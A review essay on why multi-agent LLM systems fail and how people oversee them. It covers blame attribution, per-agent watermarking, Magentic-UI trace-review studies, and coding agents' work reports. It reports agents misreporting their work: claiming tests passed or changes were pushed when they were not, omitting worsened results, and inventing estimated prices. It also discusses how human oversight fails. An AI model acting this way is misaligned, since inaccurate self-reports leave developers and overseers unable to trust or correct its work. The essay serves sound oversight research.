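Some failures aren't caused by a single agent. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues studied 150 traces closely to develop MAST, a taxonomy of multi-agent system failures, then used it to label more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks. MAST groups 14 kinds of failure into three categories: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. Misalignment between agents, which includes withholding information and ignoring what another agent said, accounts for about a third of the failures.

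The annotators agreed closely on these labels, with a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the labels identify the kind of failure, not the agent that caused it. Two people can agree that information got lost between two agents and still disagree about whether the fault lies with the agent that didn't mention it or the one that didn't ask for it.

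The decisive error is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. This definition is supposed to settle disputes over which agent caused a failure. Jin and colleagues specify that the correction must have been feasible at that point.

The following invented example, in which three agents pay a company's bills, has two decisive errors:

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
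| 1 | Reader | Reads an invoice for £1,250 and reports the amount as £12,500 |
| 2 | Checker | Compares the amount with the purchase order, which says £1,250, and approves £12,500 |
| 3 | Payer | Pays £12,500 |

The company would have paid the right sum if the reader had copied the amount correctly, or if the checker had noticed the mismatch and sent the invoice back. The definition selects the reader only because the reader acted first.

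There is a good case for blaming the checker instead. The company added it because it expected the reader to make occasional mistakes. If the checker had caught this one, the run would have succeeded, and the mistake would not have appeared in a benchmark of failed runs. Whether the same mistake by the reader causes a failure therefore depends on what another agent does afterwards.

Error rates don't show which agent caused the failure either. Suppose the reader gets 2% of amounts wrong and the checker misses 10% of those mistakes. The company then pays the wrong sum on 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2% of invoices, or 1 in 500. Halving either error rate would have the same effect, cutting this to 1 in 1,000. A developer would probably start with whichever agent is easier to fix. A manager who wants to know which agent failed in its duty might choose the checker, whose only task was to catch such mistakes.

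Researchers also label different things. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) looks for the origin of a failure, the earliest step at which the run went off course in a way that led to the failure. The paper compares these origins with the human labels of the decisive error in 88 Who&When runs. An origin earlier than the decisive error is consistent with both definitions, so the paper counts only a later origin as a disagreement.

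Who&When Pro handles the ambiguity by accepting more than one answer for some runs. A tool can then get credit for picking the checker where a single-answer key would list only the reader, but the person using the tool still has to choose what to fix.

Annotators who work from a log also have to predict how the run would have continued after a correction, as DeFA's model does when it compares suspects. Counterfactual reruns would test these predictions, but in the invoice example they would probably confirm that both corrections work, so annotators still couldn't choose between the reader and the checker.

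### When only the final text survives

All of these methods need a log that says which agent wrote what, and often nobody outside the company has one. A user may paste an AI-written report into an email, or a company may remove the agents' names before sharing a transcript. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording authorship in the text itself. Its method, implicit execution tracing, is a form of watermarking in which each agent leaves its own statistical mark.

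A language model writes one token at a time, scoring every token in its vocabulary and picking one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be picked. Implicit execution tracing adjusts the scores slightly before each pick. Each agent has its own key, which determines a pattern of small increases and decreases. The key and the few preceding tokens also determine how the vocabulary is shuffled, so the pattern favours different tokens at each position. Over a long enough passage, an agent's text contains more of the tokens its key favours than chance would produce.

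An auditor who has the keys can test a text against each of them. For token *j* and agent *a*, the auditor calculates a number *x*ⱼ(*a*) that measures how well the token fits that agent's pattern, and then averages it over a window of *w* tokens starting at position *t*:

*f*(*t*, *a*) = (1/*w*) × (*x*ₜ(*a*) + … + *x*ₜ₊𝓌₋₁(*a*))

The agent with the highest average probably wrote that stretch. A statistical test on the leading agent's margin then finds where one agent's text ends and another's begins.

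In tests on teams of four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, working from the text alone, correctly assigned less than 33%. Two existing watermarking schemes, adapted to give each agent its own key, reached 74% to 84%, so the new method's advantage on this measure is small. A simpler statistical method, which compared the wording with a profile of each agent, reached 73% to 77% without any watermark. Adding the watermarks did not significantly change the performance of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on two sets of maths problems.

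The gain was smaller when the researchers used the recovered names to look for errors. They removed the agents' names from Who&When logs and applied the three 2025 methods. Without names, the best agent accuracy fell from 54.3% to 4.2%. The watermarks raised agent accuracy to between 21.5% and 24.5%. Step accuracy rose by at most about four points, from 10.3% to 14.7% with the method that reads one step at a time.

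These logs still contained the agents' messages, so the test was easier than the paper's title suggests. In many systems, one agent writes the entire final answer. In the ticket example, the booking agent writes the last message the user receives, so even a perfect watermark would identify only that agent. It would not reveal that the orchestrator dropped a word, because the message contains none of the orchestrator's text.

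The method also requires whoever runs each agent to apply the watermark as the text is produced, and a trusted auditor to keep a registry that links each agent to its key. An ordinary user can't check a text without that auditor. The auditor has to be highly trustworthy, because someone with an agent's key could presumably produce text that carries its mark. Nian, Cao and colleagues assume that the agents are honest and leave forgery and deliberate removal for others to study. Heavy rewriting gradually erases the signal, and short messages contain little text to average over.

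Even when it works, a watermark shows only which agent wrote a passage, not whether the passage is true, what information the agent had, or whether it was following another agent's instructions. If the invoice team's final report includes "£12,500 approved" with the checker's watermark, the auditor still doesn't know whether the checker saw the purchase order. To find out, the auditor needs a record of what the checker received and compared.

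*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a format for such records, with fields for the claim, the evidence for it, the tests it went through and the verdict. A system would have to write a record before clearing a plan or making any other lasting change. The checker would then have to list its evidence before the payment went out, and an auditor could see whether the purchase order was on the list. This is only a design so far, and the paper leaves testing it in a working system to future work.

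## Magentic-UI: whether people find errors by reading a trace

A reader can miss a mistake even when the log contains all the evidence of it. A survey of 86 deployed systems, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found that 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington have tested how well people do this with Magentic-UI, an open-source interface for working with a team of agents on web tasks. Magentic-UI is meant for people who use agents as well as those who build them, and it lets them see and control much more than an AutoGen transcript does.

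### What the user sees and controls

The agents in Magentic-UI are adapted from Magentic-One, the ready-made team that failed the baseball question. An orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, write and run code, and handle files. It also treats the user as a team member and can hand them a step when the other agents get stuck.

In *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), the orchestrator first turns the request into a plan of plain-English steps, each assigned to an agent. The user can edit the steps or ask for changes, and the agents don't start until the user accepts the plan. While they work, the user can watch the browser live, pause the run, take over the browser and hand it back. Each action appears as a line of text, with an icon that opens the matching screenshot. When the agents finish a step, the interface collapses that step's actions under a summary. At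 the end, the user receives a final answer and can check it by reopening the steps or asking a follow-up question.

Magentic-UI also asks for approval before some actions. Its developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires the user's approval, and scrolling never does. Clicking a button may be irreversible, so a language model decides whether to ask. In the ticket example, the system would probably ask before paying, but the user would still have to notice that the £31 ticket was non-refundable.

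### Three tasks at once

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check Magentic-UI's work. Each study had 12 participants, all of whom worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents.

The initial study gave people the standard interface and three tasks to run at the same time. They could edit the plans, intervene and try again. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, these were the results:

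| Task | Wrong outcomes | Usual problem |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant in the cart | 1 of 9 | An item that the log listed was missing from the cart |
| Save all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site to a file | 5 of 10 | The agent didn't scroll through the appetizer section |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent estimated a price it couldn't find |

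In the aquarium task, the agent had to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for two adults and two children, aged 5 and 2, who would visit the Seattle Aquarium four times in a year. In six of the attempts, it couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three reached the correct answer.

The question also left some choices open. Ticket prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed differed on whether to use the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices. Washington residents pay a different price, and the agent assumed the family lived elsewhere. Two participants caught this, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. The researchers counted the agent's default choices as correct unless a participant had asked for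 something else, so a stricter standard could only have made the results worse.

One participant saw that the agent was taking prices from an unofficial website and said this defeated the point, but decided they were "just gonna trust it". Mozannar and colleagues, who appear to describe the same sessions, add that this person felt confident leaving several tasks running because the system seemed to have so many safeguards.

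In the one failed pizza order, the trace itself was wrong. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries, and the log recorded three items going into the cart, but the cart in the browser contained only two. The participant read the log and believed it, and reading it more carefully would not have helped.

Several people focused on the final result or opened the trace only when the result looked odd. People who check this way can catch an absurd total, but they would miss an estimated ticket price because the total still looks normal.

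### Three ways to shorten a trace

Participants found the text, plans and screenshots long and repetitive, especially when they returned to a task after doing something else. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore designed three kinds of summary and prepared them by hand, to test the designs before building software to produce them. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the earlier study, used the summaries to judge finished runs on questions from AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks.

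| Design | What it shows | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions, in order | 39% | 92% | 7 min 7 s |
| Citation | The answer and a short justification, with underlined phrases that open screenshots | 52% | 83% | 4 min 54 s |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9 min 2 s |

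A requirement is something that must be true for the answer to be correct. An assumption is a choice the agent made that the user didn't specify, such as treating the family as non-residents. For the train ticket, "refundable" would be a requirement, and a reader would see at once that the £31 fare didn't meet it. This works only if the checklist is built from the user's request. If the software built it from the orchestrator's message to the search agent, which omitted "refundable", the checklist would omit it too.

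The percentages correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23. Each design had its own set of questions, so the flowchart may have been tested on harder errors. People who used the specification took the longest and opened the full trace most often (eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation design). The specification may have worked partly because it was hard to follow without the full trace.

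The participants' opinions are consistent with this. On average they liked the full Magentic-UI trace least, but the eight people asked which display would best help them check an answer ranked that trace highest.

### Faster and more confident, with the same errors missed

For the last study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot, with the important part highlighted.

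Twelve new participants each judged four finished runs with this interface and four with the standard trace. Half of the runs' answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely, had about five minutes per run, and rated their confidence in each judgment from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Standard trace | New interface | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
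| Time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' *g* expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations, so that researchers can compare effects measured in different units:

*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*

Here *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the averages with the new and the standard interface, *s* is the standard deviation of the two sets of scores taken together, and *J*, which is slightly below 1, corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. For confidence after a missed error, the averages differ by 1.18 points and the standard deviation is about 1.34, which gives 0.88. Multiplying by *J*, which is 0.96 here, gives 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The negative value for time means people were faster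 with the new interface.

These estimates are very uncertain because the study had only 12 participants. The interval for time includes zero, so the new interface may not have made people faster, although the paper's abstract states that it did. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized harm to a large benefit, so the study can't rule out that the interface helps. When 12 people each try two versions, a study can reliably detect only a large effect, of roughly 0.9 standard deviations.

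The raw counts are more discouraging than the effect size for accuracy. The published percentages and averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with the standard trace and 13 of 24 with the new interface. Accuracy rose slightly only because two participants wrongly rejected a right answer with the standard trace, and nobody did with the new interface.

The rise in confidence is the most worrying result. With the standard trace, people who accepted an answer were less confident when it was wrong (3.64) than when it was right (5.05), so rechecking the answers they felt unsure about would have found some of the errors. With the new interface, confidence was 4.82 for wrong answers and 4.71 for right ones, so low confidence no longer helped identify errors. This result too needs a larger study, because it rests on 11 missed errors per interface, and the calculation appears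 to treat them as independent even though one person may have missed several.

The green ticks may be partly responsible, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest. They based the checklists on the agent's account of the run, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. The interface thus made the agent's self-report look like the result of a check.

### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

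Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. Half of the people in the comparison of summaries gave this reason. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct".

A summary of the process looks much the same whether or not the agent carried it out properly. For the aquarium, a sensible process is to find the ticket prices, find the pass prices, multiply the tickets by four visits and compare. The summary would list the same steps if the agent had made up a ticket price. If a sensible process appears in 95% of runs with right answers and 90% of runs with wrong ones, seeing one should raise the odds that the answer is right by a factor of only about 1.06 (0.95/0.90), but participants treated it as much stronger evidence than that.

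The details that would expose an error are in the individual actions, and there are too many actions to read comfortably. People therefore checked what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and overlooked errors elsewhere. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that describing and summarizing an agent's steps creates "an illusion of accountability".

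Even a patient reader of a trace has trouble seeing what the agent didn't do. The agent didn't scroll through the tuna appetizers, and the log had no entry showing this. In the final study, every participant felt that the agent hadn't been thorough enough on at least one task. One said they could check particular facts but not whether the search was complete.

Earlier research on AI explanations found similar problems with simpler systems. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a large body of work in which explaining an AI system's behaviour often failed to improve people's decisions or reduce overreliance (accepting the system's output when it is wrong). An explanation can increase overreliance by giving people a reason to trust the output. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations can reduce overreliance when they make an answer easier to check. A highlighted price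 on a screenshot makes checking easier, whereas a paragraph about the agent's strategy gives the reader more to evaluate.

### What people add to agents

Agents can still do better with help. Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. It answered 30.3% correctly on its own and 51.9% with help from a simulated user, a language model that had access to a human-written plan for each question. Magentic-UI asked the simulated user for help in only 10% of the tasks.

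This result is stronger evidence about the value of good information than about oversight. The simulated user also supplied the answer whenever Magentic-UI failed to give one, which happened in 18% of the tasks. It never had to notice an error in a long trace while thinking about something else. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite several other systems in which people and agents together outperformed the agents alone, including one test with real users, Collaborative Gym, where communication errors occurred in 65% of cases.

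A higher bar is for the human-AI team to outperform whichever of the two does better alone. A 2024 review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that, on average, it did not. Most of those experiments studied earlier kinds of AI system. Agents differ in an important way, since a person can step in before the work is finished.

The timing of the intervention seems to matter a good deal. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent that operates a web browser, with 48 participants. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent, and in how closely they involved the person. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies didn't improve people's ability to stop a problematic action to the same degree once it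 had appeared on the screen. Interviews suggested that people intervened when they recognized that a moment needed their judgment, and that having more controls was not enough.

Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) calls the distance between what a user asks for and what an agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". An editable plan lets the user close the first part of this gap, between goal and plan. In the ticket example, a user who read the plan could put "refundable" back before the search began. In the aquarium task, the plan was fine, but the agent went wrong while carrying it out.

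Review after the run can also work better than the Magentic-UI studies suggest. Wu and colleagues, who redrew finished runs as diagrams, tested them on office tasks such as screening job applications and sorting customer reviews. People recognized that a run had failed in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram and in 7 of 23 without it. The benefit depended heavily on the error:

| Error in the run | Noticed without diagram | Noticed with diagram |
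|---|---|---|
| Treated a fictional place in a CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Sent two groups of news articles to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Never saved the non-fiction books to their own sheet | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Read the existing reviews but didn't use them to remove duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

The diagram helped most when an error changed the diagram's shape. One participant worked out that there should have been a third branch for the non-fiction books. The error about the fictional place didn't change the shape, because the agent performed the right step on bad information. This may explain why a diagram did well here while the flowchart did worst in the Magentic-UI comparison, where the errors were mostly inside individual steps. Readers in Wu and colleagues' study could also open a step to see its inputs and outputs, and run it again.

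Participants who looked only at the output noticed the failure in 1 of 10 sessions, while those who compared sources, for instance by checking the output against the original request, noticed it in 17 of 23. Those who compared sources may already have been better at finding errors, so the comparing may explain only part of the difference.

However, every run that participants reviewed in this study contained an error, so someone who distrusted everything would have scored 100%. The results therefore don't show whether the diagram also leads people to reject good work. The Magentic-UI studies did include correct answers, and people rarely rejected them.

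*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) recommends organizing an agent's actions by goal instead of chronologically, and backing them with screenshots or short replays. The green-tick interface was already close to this design, and users found no more errors with it than with the old one. A better display would probably have to base the tick on something other than the agent's own claims. For example, separate software could look for the word "refundable" on the ticket itself.

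Reviewing takes time as well as skill, and a team can't tell from an agent's accuracy how much review it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%.

### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) are more pessimistic. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people get worse at supervising agents the longer they do it.

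Agents produce text and requests for approval faster than people can consider them, so people start approving by habit. Because the agents do the work, people also get less practice at it and lose track of the situation. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that a better machine leaves its operator less prepared for the rare failure it can't handle. Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, the agents may learn to write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which makes careful review even less likely.

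In the final Magentic-UI study, participants accepted almost half of the wrong answers, even though checking was their only task and they could use the whole web to do it. One participant said they could "shut [their] brain off" when using such systems. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 programmers, also examined how people miss silent flaws in an agent's work.

A hard task and a poor display are enough to explain these results. The failures don't show that oversight eroded anyone's skills, because each session lasted only about an hour and most participants were new to Magentic-UI. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who supervise agents do lose skills, citing research into other kinds of automation, a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI, and programmers' testimony that reviewing is tedious. This evidence makes the claim plausible, but their position paper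 reports no new experiment.

People might equally improve with practice. Several participants in the initial Magentic-UI study expected to learn, with more time, what the system could do and where to focus their checks. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people did learn to judge the results of tools like search engines, but that agents differ because they ask people to authorize actions in a plan that is still unfolding. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. Adapting may be difficult for these reasons, but only a long-term study could establish whether people do it.

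The evidence is mixed on whether better tools will solve the problem. Wu and colleagues' diagrams roughly doubled the number of failures people noticed, more than one would expect if the only problem were tired or careless readers. But Magentic-UI's new green-tick display left people more confident in wrong answers and no better at catching them. A company that compared it with the old display on speed or user confidence would still have chosen it. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar feedback loop in which the training process, rather than a designer, makes the choice, though nobody has yet shown that training on approvals has this effect on agents.

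Mitchell and colleagues agree that tools are necessary but want employers to change the work too, with breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. They also propose that reviewers write down their own judgment before they see the agent's, and that the system ask them what evidence would change their minds. Both measures are meant to keep reviewers from accepting an explanation just because it sounds reasonable. But they take time, and people may resist them. Half of the participants in the initial Magentic-UI study thought it unnecessary to approve adding items to a cart, and one said that watching the agent throughout "defeats the whole purpose".

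Mitchell and colleagues propose that employers plant known errors in an agent's work and record how many its reviewers catch, though they warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results. The method could also test their main claim, that overseeing agents makes people worse at it. If reviewers caught fewer planted errors after six months of supervising agents, while colleagues who still did the work by hand caught as many as before, that would be good evidence for the claim. If the reviewers caught more, the case for adaptation would be stronger.

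## Coding agents: what their reports leave out

In the Magentic-UI studies, people checked an agent's work because researchers had asked them to. A developer who hands a task to a coding agent often does something else while it works, then reads its closing summary. The summary might list the files the agent edited, the tests it ran and the bug it fixed. The agent wrote that summary, so a developer who reads nothing else is relying on a self-report.

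*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who complained that a program couldn't find some tables in its database. The agent added code to create them and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before the program looks for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent found the cause only after the user objected. Its routine for creating the tables discarded every command because each one began with a comment.

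### Three records of the same work

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares three records from a coding session: the agent's stated plan, the log of its tool calls, and its self-report (its final message to the user). The agent writes the plan and the report but not the log, so the log can be used to check both.

The researchers used SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions from developers working on their own projects. It contains 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls, and 83% of the sessions come from one product, Anthropic's Claude Code. A language model split each report into separate claims. Simple rules, with a model for the harder cases, then matched each claim to an action in the log. Omission is the share of actions that no claim matched:

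*Omission* = 1 − (actions that match a claim) / (all actions in the log)

The average was 0.906, so the average report mentioned about one action in eleven. The researchers also gave a model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken. They scored this list against the log using F1, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The average was 0.202, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log.

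Both figures largely reflect how much shorter reports are than logs. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Each claim can match only one action, even a claim like "I updated all twelve test files", so a report with four claims covers at most 4/59, or 7%, of a log that long. The F1 score is similarly limited because it is twice the number of correct items divided by the combined length of the two lists. A list of four correct actions would score only 8/63, or 0.13, against a log of 59.

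Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. A report that leaves out much of the work is therefore only a weak sign that the work went badly.

### When an omission does harm

A good summary should leave out most steps. A developer doesn't need to know that the agent opened twenty files before finding the right one, and a report that covered all 59 actions would be as long as the log. The omission score counts every action equally, so omitting a file search raises it as much as omitting a folder deletion.

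An omission is harmful if the missing fact would have changed what the developer did next, such as testing the work, undoing it or rejecting it. Such facts include a failed test, a requirement the agent skipped, or a change outside the task. The booking agent's message about the £31 ticket left out very little, but it omitted the one detail the user needed, that the ticket was non-refundable.

A better measure would cover only the actions that matter to the developer. Some are easy to pick out, such as commands that are hard to reverse, like deleting a folder and its contents. In SWE-chat, 1,148 tool calls (0.3%) matched a pattern for such commands. A report would have to mention these, though it could safely omit nearly everything else. Whether other actions matter depends on the task, since editing a settings file may be the purpose of one request and an unwelcome side effect of another.

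*AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, describes a clearly harmful omission. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had recorded that four results got worse in the version it delivered, but it left all four out of its report. It also wrote that two tasks had scored zero in every round, although its own records showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them.

### Reports that resemble the plan

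A report can also describe the work the agent planned instead of the work it did. To test for this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced each record to a sequence of action types, such as reading a file, writing to one or running a command. They then measured how far the log departed from the plan:

*Divergence* = 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*) / |*P*|

*P* is the plan, *L* is the log and |*P*| is the number of planned steps. LCS, the longest common subsequence, is the largest number of steps that appear in both the plan and the log in the same order, with gaps allowed. Divergence is 0 if the agent carried out every planned step in order and 1 if it carried out none.

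A second measure, which they call repair, compares the report *R* with both of the other records:

*Repair* = LCS(*R*, *P*) / |*R*| − LCS(*R*, *L*) / |*R*|

Repair is positive if the report fits the plan better than the log, and negative if it fits the log better. Suppose an agent plans to read some code, edit it and run the tests, but runs the tests before making the edit:

| Record | First | Second | Third |
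|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Read | Write | Run |
| Log | Read | Run | Write |
| Report | Read | Write | Run |

The plan and the log share two steps in the same order ("read, write" or "read, run"), so divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. The report shares all three steps with the plan and two with the log, so repair is 3/3 − 2/3 = +1/3. Omission is zero because the report mentions every action, but a developer reading it would conclude that the tests had checked the edit, when they had run on the old code.

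In the 2,327 sessions that had all three records, the median repair score was exactly zero and 39% of the scores were positive, so reports didn't generally fit the plan better than the log. But repair scores rose with divergence, by about 0.77 points between a session that followed its plan completely and one that didn't follow it at all. Reports tended to fit the log better when agents kept to the plan, and to fit the abandoned plan better when agents departed furthest from it.

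Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't know why. Training may favour coherent stories, or the model may use the plan as an outline for its summary. They also note that the result doesn't show any intent to mislead or any errors in the reported outcomes.

Some of the effect may come from how the method sorts actions. In one of the paper's sessions, the agent searched files with the command-line tool grep, and the method counted the searches as running commands, not as reading. Suppose an agent planned to read, write and run, and did exactly that, but used grep for the reading. Its log would be run, write, run. Divergence and repair would both be 1/3, just as in the table, even though the report was accurate. The method also relies on a model to extract the plans, and in a hand check of 171 extracted steps, 33 weren't in the agent's text. Reading a sample of the high-repair sessions by hand would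 help determine how many reports were misleading.

### Claims of success

The researchers also hoped to measure how many claims in the reports were unsupported, but the model they used as a judge proved unreliable. A person checked whether the log supported each of 99 claims that the simple rules hadn't been able to match. The model had accepted 66 of them, and the person accepted 36. In 37 of their 44 disagreements, the model had accepted a claim that the person rejected. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the model's overall estimate that 35% of claims were unsupported. Anyone who plans to use one model to check another's reports should run a similar comparison first.

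The person's count isn't an estimate for all reports either, because the sample left out the easier claims. But the rejected claims show what can go wrong. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running them. Another wrote that it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log contained no push command.

Yang and colleagues provide a better estimate. They compared 435 work reports from SWE-chat by hand with the records of the work. In 162 of the reports (37%), they found at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support. They counted a report only if the agent had claimed more than its records established, so a missing test or a brief report was not enough by itself.

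They also studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user objected. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success. Resolving such a problem took an average of 4.3 further turns from the user and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's time.

Agents' admissions of failure seem more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* found nine reports that the agents' own records contradicted, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. The numbers are small, but a developer with limited time should probably concentrate on checking claims of success.

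The largest study of the problem, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), relies on developers' complaints. Tang, Chen and colleagues used a language model to search 20,574 sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to an agent's work. Of the 16,118 episodes they found, 22.6% involved an inaccurate self-report. This is a share of complaints rather than sessions, and it excludes false reports that nobody noticed.

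Between February 2025 and April 2026, users complained less often per message, but a growing share of their complaints were about inaccurate reports. Part of that growth may come from the increased use of command-line sessions, where misreporting made up 27% of complaints, compared with 20% in code editors. The share also rose within each group, but not by a statistically significant amount.

Agents rarely fix problems without prompting. Among episodes of all kinds that visibly ended in a fix, the agent made the fix unprompted in 3% and only after the developer objected in 91%. All three studies of real sessions draw on SWE-chat, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate sources.

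### Code that looks right

A developer who distrusts the report can examine the code instead. *Looks Fine to Me* tested how well this works with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short tasks in which a coding agent wrote a function. The code was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect that the automatic checks missed in two, and had a visible defect in the other two, where a check failed with a comment explaining the problem. Participants could hand in their work only after it passed the checks, but they were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

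Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| How the attempt ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it | 5 |
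| Recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Failures were more often due to checks that couldn't have exposed the defect than to a lack of effort. Participants did more than the study required in all but six tasks. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. To think of that test, a participant had to consider what the code might get wrong, and asking the agent to "check the code" was no substitute.

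Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect, as in the last Magentic-UI study. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed or failed to fix it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks they got right and 5.8 minutes on the others.

Participants also improved after seeing their results, fixing 51% of silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They checked about as often as before but chose better what to check. This mildly supports the view that people can learn to supervise agents. However, one participant said the results had made them suspect "a trap in the questions", a clue that ordinary work doesn't provide.

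The overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. The tasks were also much shorter than most real programming work, so the study can't establish how often professional developers miss defects in their own projects.

### Approving without looking

Developers can also supervise an agent while it works. Like Magentic-UI, many coding agents ask for permission before certain actions, such as running a command or deleting a file. In principle, this lets the developer prevent harm that a report would reveal too late, if at all.

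Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This alone doesn't prove that they are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do object when they have something more substantial to judge.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check that uses a model to block risky actions stopped 89% of the same commands.

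Anthropic published these results to support making the automatic check its default. The testers also had no files of their own to lose, so people may be more careful in their own projects. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because the testers had just as little at stake at the start.

Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses approval prompts. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to 9%. Experienced users may have switched from approving each step to watching for signs of trouble, which could be sensible.

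Developers who carefully review a coding agent's code don't necessarily review its actions carefully before approving them. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven kinds of action, such as reading secret files, going online and running destructive commands. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among the rest, 67% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

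Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it doesn't seem to arise only because heavy users hear of more problems and approve more actions. The survey relies on volunteers' descriptions of their own habits, and some may be reluctant to admit careless ones.

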